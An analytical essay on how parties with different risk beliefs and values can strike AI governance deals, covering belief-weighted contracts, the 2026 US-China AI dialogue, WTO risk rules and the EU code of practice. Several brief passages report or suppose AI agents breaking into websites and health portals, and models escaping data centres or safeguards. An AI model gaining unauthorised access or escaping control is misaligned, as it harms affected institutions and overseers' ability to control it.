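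To see how the priorities shift, suppose a developer and a government share a research system and start with equal weights. Each month, either one owner uses it the whole time or each uses it half the time. As with the cake, each owner values the whole month at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Before dividing the month, the system checks whether outside testers have just found a serious flaw in a frontier model. The developer thinks the chance of this is 10% each month, and the government thinks it is 40%.

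A month without a flaw multiplies the developer's weight by 0.9 and the government's by 0.6, so the developer's weight grows by half relative to the government's. A flaw multiplies the weights by 0.1 and 0.4, which cuts the developer's relative weight to a quarter of what it was. The owners share the month equally unless one has more than twice the other's weight.

| Month | What testers found | Developer's weight divided by government's | Who uses the system |
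|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flaw | 1.5 | Half each |
| 2 | No flaw | 2.25 | Developer |
| 3 | Flaw | 0.56 | Half each |
| 4 | Flaw | 0.14 | Government |

Both owners prefer this arrangement at the start because, over the first two months, the developer expects 42.3 units and the government 43.2, compared with 40 each if they always shared the time equally.

### Why the loser may call it unfair

In the second month, the government gets nothing, though an equal split would have given it 20 units. It may reasonably object that two months without a flaw prove very little, since under its own forecast there was a 36% chance of that happening. It also needs the system as much as before. If it was using its share for safety tests, citizens lose those tests because their officials made a poor forecast or were unlucky.

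Critch admits that it is a little counterintuitive to reward the better forecaster by giving more weight to what that person wants. Critch and Russell expect such contracts to help negotiations only if the parties still honour them after the bets are settled. By then, the loser has a reason to abandon the contract, and a newly elected government may feel little obligation to honour its predecessor's bet.

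Bets about catastrophe are especially hard to settle. Critch's example is a bet on whether the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will arrive tomorrow. Whoever is right gets more control over the machine, but that control may not be worth much if the Horsemen arrive. Suppose a regulator puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and a developer puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise the developer's relative weight by about 9%. A catastrophe would multiply the regulator's relative weight by ten, but there might be nothing left to control.

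The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. A system that served only the developer would also be Pareto-optimal, but the government would do better without it. Critch assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. He notes that in practice they may have reasons to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal.

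### When both sides expect to win

Suppose two states are deciding whether to race each other to build a powerful AI system. Each values winning at +10, losing at −20 and not racing at 0. Each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so each expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4 and supports the race.

Only one of the two states can win, so their payoffs always add up to −10, and so do their expected payoffs under any forecast they share. They therefore can't both expect to gain from racing if they share a forecast. This conclusion doesn't require comparing one state's utility with the other's, because each state gains from racing only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds, and they can't both have a chance that high.

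In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe a similar case in which two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Gilboa and his coauthors claim that the men's agreement is not a good reason to allow the duel, but they don't claim that society should forbid it.

People can agree on what to do for conflicting reasons, which Mongin (2015) calls *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

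In Mongin's own example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want their old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. Others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. A law requiring safety tests for AI could win support in the same way. A developer might back the law because it expects its models to pass and customers to trust them more, while campaigners who want to stop those models might back it because they expect the models to fail.

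Mongin argues that an outside observer should not treat such agreement as a reason to go ahead, because the parties agree for opposite reasons. But the agreement is not a reason to reject the policy either. The testing law might still be a good idea because the test results would be useful to people who don't yet know what to expect.

In the duel paper, Gilboa and his co-authors propose a narrower rule, under which a shared preference binds society only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They show that society must then combine people's probabilities linearly, for example by averaging them, and combine their utilities in a similar way. In the race, averaging the two forecasts gives each state a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of −5.

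Agreement on probabilities can mislead too, as Mongin shows with an urn example. The same problem could arise with safety tests. Suppose a model can escape if and only if two safeguards are both faulty, and each has a 10% chance of a fault. The developer privately tests one safeguard, the government privately tests the other, and both find a fault. Each now puts the chance that the model can escape at 10%, when it is actually certain. If they shared their estimates, each would realise that the other had found a fault, because otherwise the other's estimate would be zero. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection, that the narrower rule can contradict what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information.

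### Which gains are real

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) offer a test for whether a deal is only a bet. To pass, everyone must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one forecast under which they would all prefer it. If someone who likes apples swaps fruit with someone who likes bananas, the deal passes because neither taste is mistaken. A bet between two people on the price of oil fails because no single forecast would make both of them expect to win.

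People with different beliefs can still make a deal. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose her $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor who is neutral about risk, puts it at 30%. He puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million, or $800,000. Both would still want the deal if they shared her forecast or his, because the gain comes from Barry's greater willingness to bear risk.

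In the earlier talks over testing, the conditional deal used a quick inspection to decide between immediate release and 12 months of testing. The developer prefers this deal to a fixed 4-month test only if the chance of a flaw is below 33%, and the public body prefers it only if the chance is above 58%. The deal fails because no single probability of a flaw would make both sides prefer it. This supports the planner who overruled both sides' preference for the deal.

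The gain in that example would be real if the public body valued testing only when the model had a flaw to fix, instead of valuing it equally either way. It would then prefer the conditional deal at any chance of a flaw above zero. Both sides would gain if they agreed that the chance was below 33%, because the deal would save months of useless testing.

| Deal | Shared forecasts under which both sides gain |
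|---|---|
| Trading release speed for disclosure | Any, if the parties' priorities don't depend on forecasts |
| Barry funds Agnes's company | A 30% or 90% chance of success, among others |
| Conditional testing, useful only if there is a flaw | A chance of a flaw above 0% and below 33% |
| Conditional testing, equally useful either way | None |
| Shared system that favours the better forecaster | None, compared with equal shares |
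| Race between two confident states | None |

Differences in priorities and in willingness to bear risk can therefore create real gains, as can contingent deals that direct effort where it is useful. When two sides are only betting on which of them is right, the gains are not real, because at least one side must be wrong about what it will get. Passing the test doesn't prove that a deal is wise, because the test accepts a shared forecast even if nobody holds it.

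Victoria and Paul each judge the whole outcome of their trade, including what the other does. If both held her view, or both held his, they would still think the world was better with less meat eaten and more money going to the poor. So their moral trade is not a bet on whose view is true, though it might look like one to someone who thinks that moral views can be true or false.

Different priorities can also reflect different predictions. The government may put 70 points on disclosure because it expects the test results to show serious flaws, while the developer puts only 30 on secrecy because it expects them to be harmless. The government will have given up a slower release for very little if the results are harmless, and the developer will have given up secrecy for too little if they are alarming.

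## How agreements are made without shared values

Parties that weigh harm and benefit differently can agree without resolving the difference. They can accept the same rule for different reasons, or let each side keep its own limit on risk. They can also bargain directly over how much a harm should count.

### The same rule for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the first approach its name in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People make such an agreement when they accept a particular rule or decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. Three people can vote for the same law to protect endangered species, one because the species may yield new medicines, another because she thinks people have duties to nature, and a third for religious reasons. Sunstein argued that judges often work this way, because they have to decide cases together and can't settle moral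 philosophy first.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. Some researchers worried mainly about existing harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others about far more capable future systems. Stix and Maas argued that both groups could back the same specific policies. For example, one group might want limits on publishing dangerous research because criminals and propagandists could misuse it, and the other because it feared the open development of very advanced AI. Stix and Maas recommended such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the dispute over reasons is unlikely to end soon.

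Scientists who campaigned against anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty originally allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The two countries could count interceptors without agreeing about anything else. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against other countries' missiles.

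Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues made a similar case for international cooperation in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which deals mainly with East Asia, Europe and North America. They argue that countries don't need common principles for every area of AI and can sometimes agree on a practical question while disagreeing about abstract values. They also think people often underestimate how much of the mistrust between these regions comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement, so they recommend translating important documents and exchanging researchers. Such measures would help less between two governments that already understand each other well and are competing to lead in AI.

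### When vague wording postpones the dispute

People can also agree on an abstract principle while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein treats this as a different kind of agreement, because it leaves the practical question open. Two governments that endorse "human control" of weapons haven't agreed on a rule if one thinks a commander must approve every strike and the other thinks approving the whole operation is enough.

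Stix and Maas warn that a badly drafted agreement could rely on a phrase such as "responsible AI development". Companies could then carry on as before, and the apparent consensus would make it harder to reopen the argument about principles.

The history of human rights shows how long a postponed dispute can last. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights in the late 1940s, provided that nobody asked them why. The United Nations adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but governments did not agree on binding treaties until 1966. They wrote two, partly because Western and communist states disagreed about the relative importance of civil liberties and economic rights. The United States has ratified the treaty on civil and political rights but not the one on economic and social rights, while China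 has done the reverse.

A precise rule can also stop working once the reasons behind it start to matter. Suppose a developer would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe and a regulator only 0.1%, and both support a rule that requires four months of testing. If the tests bring the estimated risk down to 0.01%, both will accept a release. If the estimate stays at 1%, the developer wants to release the model and the regulator doesn't, and the testing rule doesn't settle the matter. They could have agreed in advance which results would allow a release, but then they would have had to negotiate over the risk limit itself. Stix and Maas accept that such agreements can be brittle and describe them as a stopgap. They may still be worth having, because if the estimated risk is low enough for both sides, they never need to settle their disagreement.

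### The US-China dialogue

On September 25, 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel to communicate about incidents. The two governments had just held a first round of talks, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

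The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This is a small example of what Sunstein describes, since the two governments could schedule the same meetings without agreeing on what to call their subject.

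The United States and China left open the more important details of their communication channel for AI incidents. The White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify a call or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be on each end of the call.

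Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on what an incident might be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese website and did no damage, Washington would have to call Beijing under the trigger Triolo described but not under Chan's. Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

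The two sides had promised another exchange by November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to share methods of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

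The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed on one substantial point, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what they would be, when negotiators would draft them or how the two countries would apply them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

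The two governments did not include the military agreement in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. They also have not explained which actions count as "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. The Trump administration has not explained whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or only the operation as a whole, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

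In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The November 2026 exchange widened this principle but made it vaguer. The earlier version was easier to apply because nobody has to work out whether a nuclear strike is a major action. Neither side appears to have announced a definition of an AI incident or a date for opening the channel, so the 2026 exchange mostly produced a promise to keep talking.

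### Mistrust or different values?

Rivalry explains the agreement's vagueness better than different values do. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Little in the public record suggests that different values kept the agreement vague. Both governments want humans to stay in control of military AI, and both presumably want to avoid a war started by a software error.

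Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. He told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Under those conditions, a precise duty to report incidents is risky, because a government that reports one may reveal how its systems fail or which networks are vulnerable. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect such information.

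Mistrust can also make a channel useless after the two sides have agreed on how to use it. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. Washington calls to say that it was an accident. After a real accident, it would make this call 90% of the time. If it would make the same call after only 10% of deliberate attacks, the chance that this attack was deliberate falls to

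(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9),

or about 4.5%. But if Beijing thinks Washington would tell the same story after 90% of deliberate attacks, the call changes nothing and the chance stays at 30%. The two governments could care equally about the patients in both cases. Washington could back up its explanation with the developer's records of what the agent did, but it may not want a rival to see them.

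Disputes unrelated to AI can also close a channel. In August 2022, China suspended a hotline with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen it, but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials from both countries met in early November 2026 to work on crisis communication more generally.

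Washington and Beijing may still weigh the risks of AI differently. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", which could mean he expects little harm or weighs the benefits heavily. Neither government has stated publicly what probability of catastrophe it would accept, and they can negotiate hotlines without doing so. A difference in values could appear later, if they tried to agree on when to stop training a dangerous model.

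### Each country keeps its own limit

Countries that can't agree on one limit may be able to accept different ones. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, in force since 1995, covers food safety and animal and plant diseases. Each member chooses its own "appropriate level of protection", which many members call the "acceptable level of risk", according to a note in the agreement. The agreement doesn't limit how strict this level can be.

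Members do have to justify the measures they take to reach it. They must base these measures on a risk assessment and may not restrict trade more than they need to. If the science is insufficient, a member can act provisionally, but it has to look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

A member must also avoid arbitrary differences in the levels of protection it chooses for different situations if those differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. If a country banned imported meat because of a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death but let its own farmers sell meat with a 1 in 10,000 risk, trading partners could argue that the ban serves the farmers' interests rather than public health. The agreement therefore lets countries hold different values but gives others a way to challenge unsupported beliefs and protectionism.

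### Beef and growth hormones

The hardest test of this arrangement was a dispute over beef. Many American ranchers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community banned the practice and, from 1989, also banned imports of meat from treated cattle. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO in 1996.

In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that Europe had the right to choose stricter protection than international standards provided. But it ruled that the ban broke the agreement, because Europe hadn't based it on an adequate risk assessment. Europe's studies showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle.

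George Lucier, one of the scientists advising the WTO, estimated that about one woman in a million would develop breast cancer because of the hormones in such meat. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because Lucier had not based it on specific studies of the residues, not because the risk was too small to matter. It also rejected the accusation that the ban was disguised protectionism, citing the depth of European anxiety about hormones.

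The ruling separated the dispute over facts from the dispute over values, but it ended neither, and Europe kept the ban. In 1999, WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate with trade sanctions worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada with sanctions worth 11.3 million Canadian dollars. Europe commissioned more research and, in 2003, adopted a permanent ban on one hormone and provisional bans on five others, pending further evidence. When the case returned to the Appellate Body in 2008, the judges could not decide whether the new ban complied with the agreement.

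In 2009, the European Union opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from untreated cattle, initially 20,000 tonnes a year, and in return the United States reduced its sanctions. The EU kept its ban, and American ranchers could sell more beef that complied with it. Neither side had to accept the other's view of the risk, but the deal came 20 years after the import ban began. The two sides were allies with little reason to fear each other, and the American side had mainly lost sales, which extra sales could replace.

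### When the risk crosses the border

A similar arrangement could work for AI systems that mainly affect their own users. One country might ban AI companions for children while another allows them, and a third might require stricter tests for medical AI. The EU's AI Act already works partly like this. It applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based, and developers that find the rules too strict can keep their models out of Europe.

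The arrangement works only if a country can keep the danger out. A European who objects to hormones can avoid American beef, whatever Americans eat. Australia had no such choice when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's health data portals. VOA mentions that incident among the reasons for a US-China channel. A European ban on a model would not protect Europeans from a version that escaped from an American data centre.

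Suppose ten countries each have a company building advanced AI, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would kill people everywhere. Nine of the countries allow a risk of 1% a year, and the tenth allows none. If the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is

1 − 0.99⁹,

or about 8.6%. If the tenth country had also allowed 1%, the chance would have been 9.6%. Its strict rule therefore protects its citizens very little, and it also gives up whatever the technology would have brought. A country that would accept no more than 0.1% faces a risk 86 times as high as its limit, and it can do nothing at home to change that.

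International law has an older rule for harm that crosses borders. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in the US state of Washington. In 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible and ruled that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Australia might be able to use a similar rule after a break-in. But nobody could produce evidence of an AI catastrophe until it had happened, and compensation could not help the people it had killed.

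Governments could instead keep their own limits for local harms and negotiate a common one for risks that cross borders. They could also reverse the burden of justification. WTO rules require the strict country to support its restriction with a risk assessment, but an AI agreement could require the developer's home country to show that the risk it imposes on others is low enough. This would help a cautious government that lacks evidence about a foreign company's model, since the company and its regulators can provide that evidence much more easily.

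However, "low enough" means something different to a government that accepts a 10% risk and one that accepts 0.1%, so the two would have to bargain over how much weight to give the risk. Enforcement would also be harder than in the beef dispute. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. Sanctions as large as those the United States imposed over beef would hardly deter a government that expected to win an AI race, even if it thought the common limit was reasonable.

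### Negotiating the weight itself

*Bargaining Over Bias*, which describes a 2026 computer simulation, treats the weighting of risks against benefits as negotiable. Its 20 simulated stakeholders try to agree on a *Fairness Debt Contract* with three numbers: a fairness threshold, a weight on harm and an accuracy budget. For a bank's lending system, the threshold might be the largest permitted gap in approval rates between men and women, and the accuracy budget might limit how much worse the bank's predictions may become to meet that threshold. The weight on harm comes close to a risk-benefit weighting that all the stakeholders have to share.

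The researchers compared four ways of negotiating over 150 rounds. When every stakeholder had to consent, the group never reached a contract. The researchers' proposed method, median-then-Nash, uses the median of the stakeholders' positions to narrow the range of possible contracts, then picks one by Nash bargaining. It produced a contract in every round. The stakeholders' total satisfaction was 4.06 under this method, compared with 2.54 under Nash bargaining alone.

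A clear advantage of the median is that exaggeration has little effect on it. Suppose five people want harm to count 2, 3, 5, 9 and 99 times as much as benefit. The median is 5. If the person who wants 9 claims to want 999, the median is still 5, but the average rises from about 24 to about 222. Bargainers who gain from overstating their fears, like the public body that demanded $55 billion for a harm of $45 billion, would have less reason to do so at this stage. They might still exaggerate when the Nash bargaining begins.

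The higher total is weaker evidence in the method's favour. Adding up satisfaction requires deciding how much each party's satisfaction counts relative to the other's, and Nash bargaining is not designed to maximise the total. In the earlier talks over testing, the Nash solution was a 4-month test, which gave the developer 8 units and the public 2, or 10 in total. A quarter-month test gives them 11.75 and 0.5, or 12.25 in total. Measured by total satisfaction, as in the simulation, the shorter test is a 22% improvement, even though the public loses three-quarters of its gain.

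*Bargaining Over Bias* also measures only the stakeholders' satisfaction with the contract, which it distinguishes from the system's effects on people. A contract could satisfy all 20 negotiators and still leave many loan applicants worse off.

Programmers also give simulated stakeholders their preferences, while real people may form theirs as they talk. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people with no previous knowledge of AI chose fairness measures for a credit-rating system, first alone and then in three groups of six. No measure was a general favourite, and people gave many good reasons for their choices. The groups had trouble resolving conflicts and typically compromised by combining several measures.

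Combining measures doesn't always remove the need to weigh them against each other. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A bank that lends to exactly these people treats all reliable borrowers alike, but it approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. A group that wants both equal treatment of reliable borrowers and equal approval rates still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

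If people used a median to set a weight for catastrophic AI risk, the choice of participants could decide the result. Suppose 11 of 20 seats go to developers, who consider a catastrophe 9 times as bad as the gain is good, and 9 seats go to members of the public, who consider it 999 times as bad. The median is 9, so the acceptable risk level is 10%. If two of the developers' seats went to the public instead, the median would be 999 and the acceptable risk level would be 0.1%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

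Companies and governments can also refuse to take part or ignore the result. Unanimous consent failed every time in the simulation, but sovereign states usually insist on something close to it.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is probably the largest real negotiation of this kind. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, including model developers, companies that build on their models, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts, serving as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote three drafts, collected comments on each, and finished the code in July 2025. The participants didn't vote, so the chairs decided how much weight to give each group's objections.

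Developers had more access than most participants because they also met the chairs in separate workshops. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised this arrangement. It had a practical reason, since the developers would have to carry out the rules and knew most about their own models. They also had more bargaining power than the other participants because the code needed their signatures.

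The negotiators agreed that every signatory with a highly capable model must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An earlier draft also listed large-scale illegal discrimination, but the final code gives companies more discretion over it. Although the thousand participants agreed on this list, they left each company to decide when a risk is acceptable.

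OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risk. It complained that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules, which would have affected its use of copyrighted text, went too far. xAI's choice looks much more like a conflict of commercial interests than a sign that it gives little weight to catastrophe. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret because it rejected the whole code.

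A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. This made refusal less attractive and may have persuaded some companies to sign a code they would have rejected if it had been a purely voluntary promise.

### Who signed the White House accord

The accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026, is a promise of that kind. It covers internal controls, external auditors and a board committee, and no court can enforce it. Meta signed it after rejecting the European code. The company may have become more worried about AI since then, and it delayed one of its models in September over safety concerns. But an unenforceable promise binds a company less than a commitment that a regulator can check, so Meta could have given catastrophe the same weight both times.

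Five of the six companies build frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, sells the chips those models run on. All six could lose money if development slowed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the European code, were not among the signatories.

Nobody signed on behalf of Congress, the states, workers or people outside the United States. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. No signatory took a similar position. Trump could claim to speak for American voters because they had elected him, but many people outside the country, who had no vote, would also suffer in a catastrophe.

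The accord sets no common limit on risk, so each company decides for itself when a model is safe enough, and the result depends mostly on how the companies weigh risks and benefits. Trump's views also mattered, because they affected what would happen without a deal. He opposed binding rules, so a company that walked away had little reason to expect a strict federal law instead. In Europe, the law applied whether or not a company signed. This difference in bargaining power could explain why the European code is more demanding than the accord, even if officials in Brussels and Washington weighed AI's risks the same way.

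The accord might do more to reduce mistrust between the companies. Several executives have said that they would be more careful if their rivals were too, and external auditors could give each company some assurance about what the others are doing. The auditors would have to share some of their findings outside the company that pays them. They would also need a common standard, because two companies could each keep to their own limits even if one company's limits were less strict.
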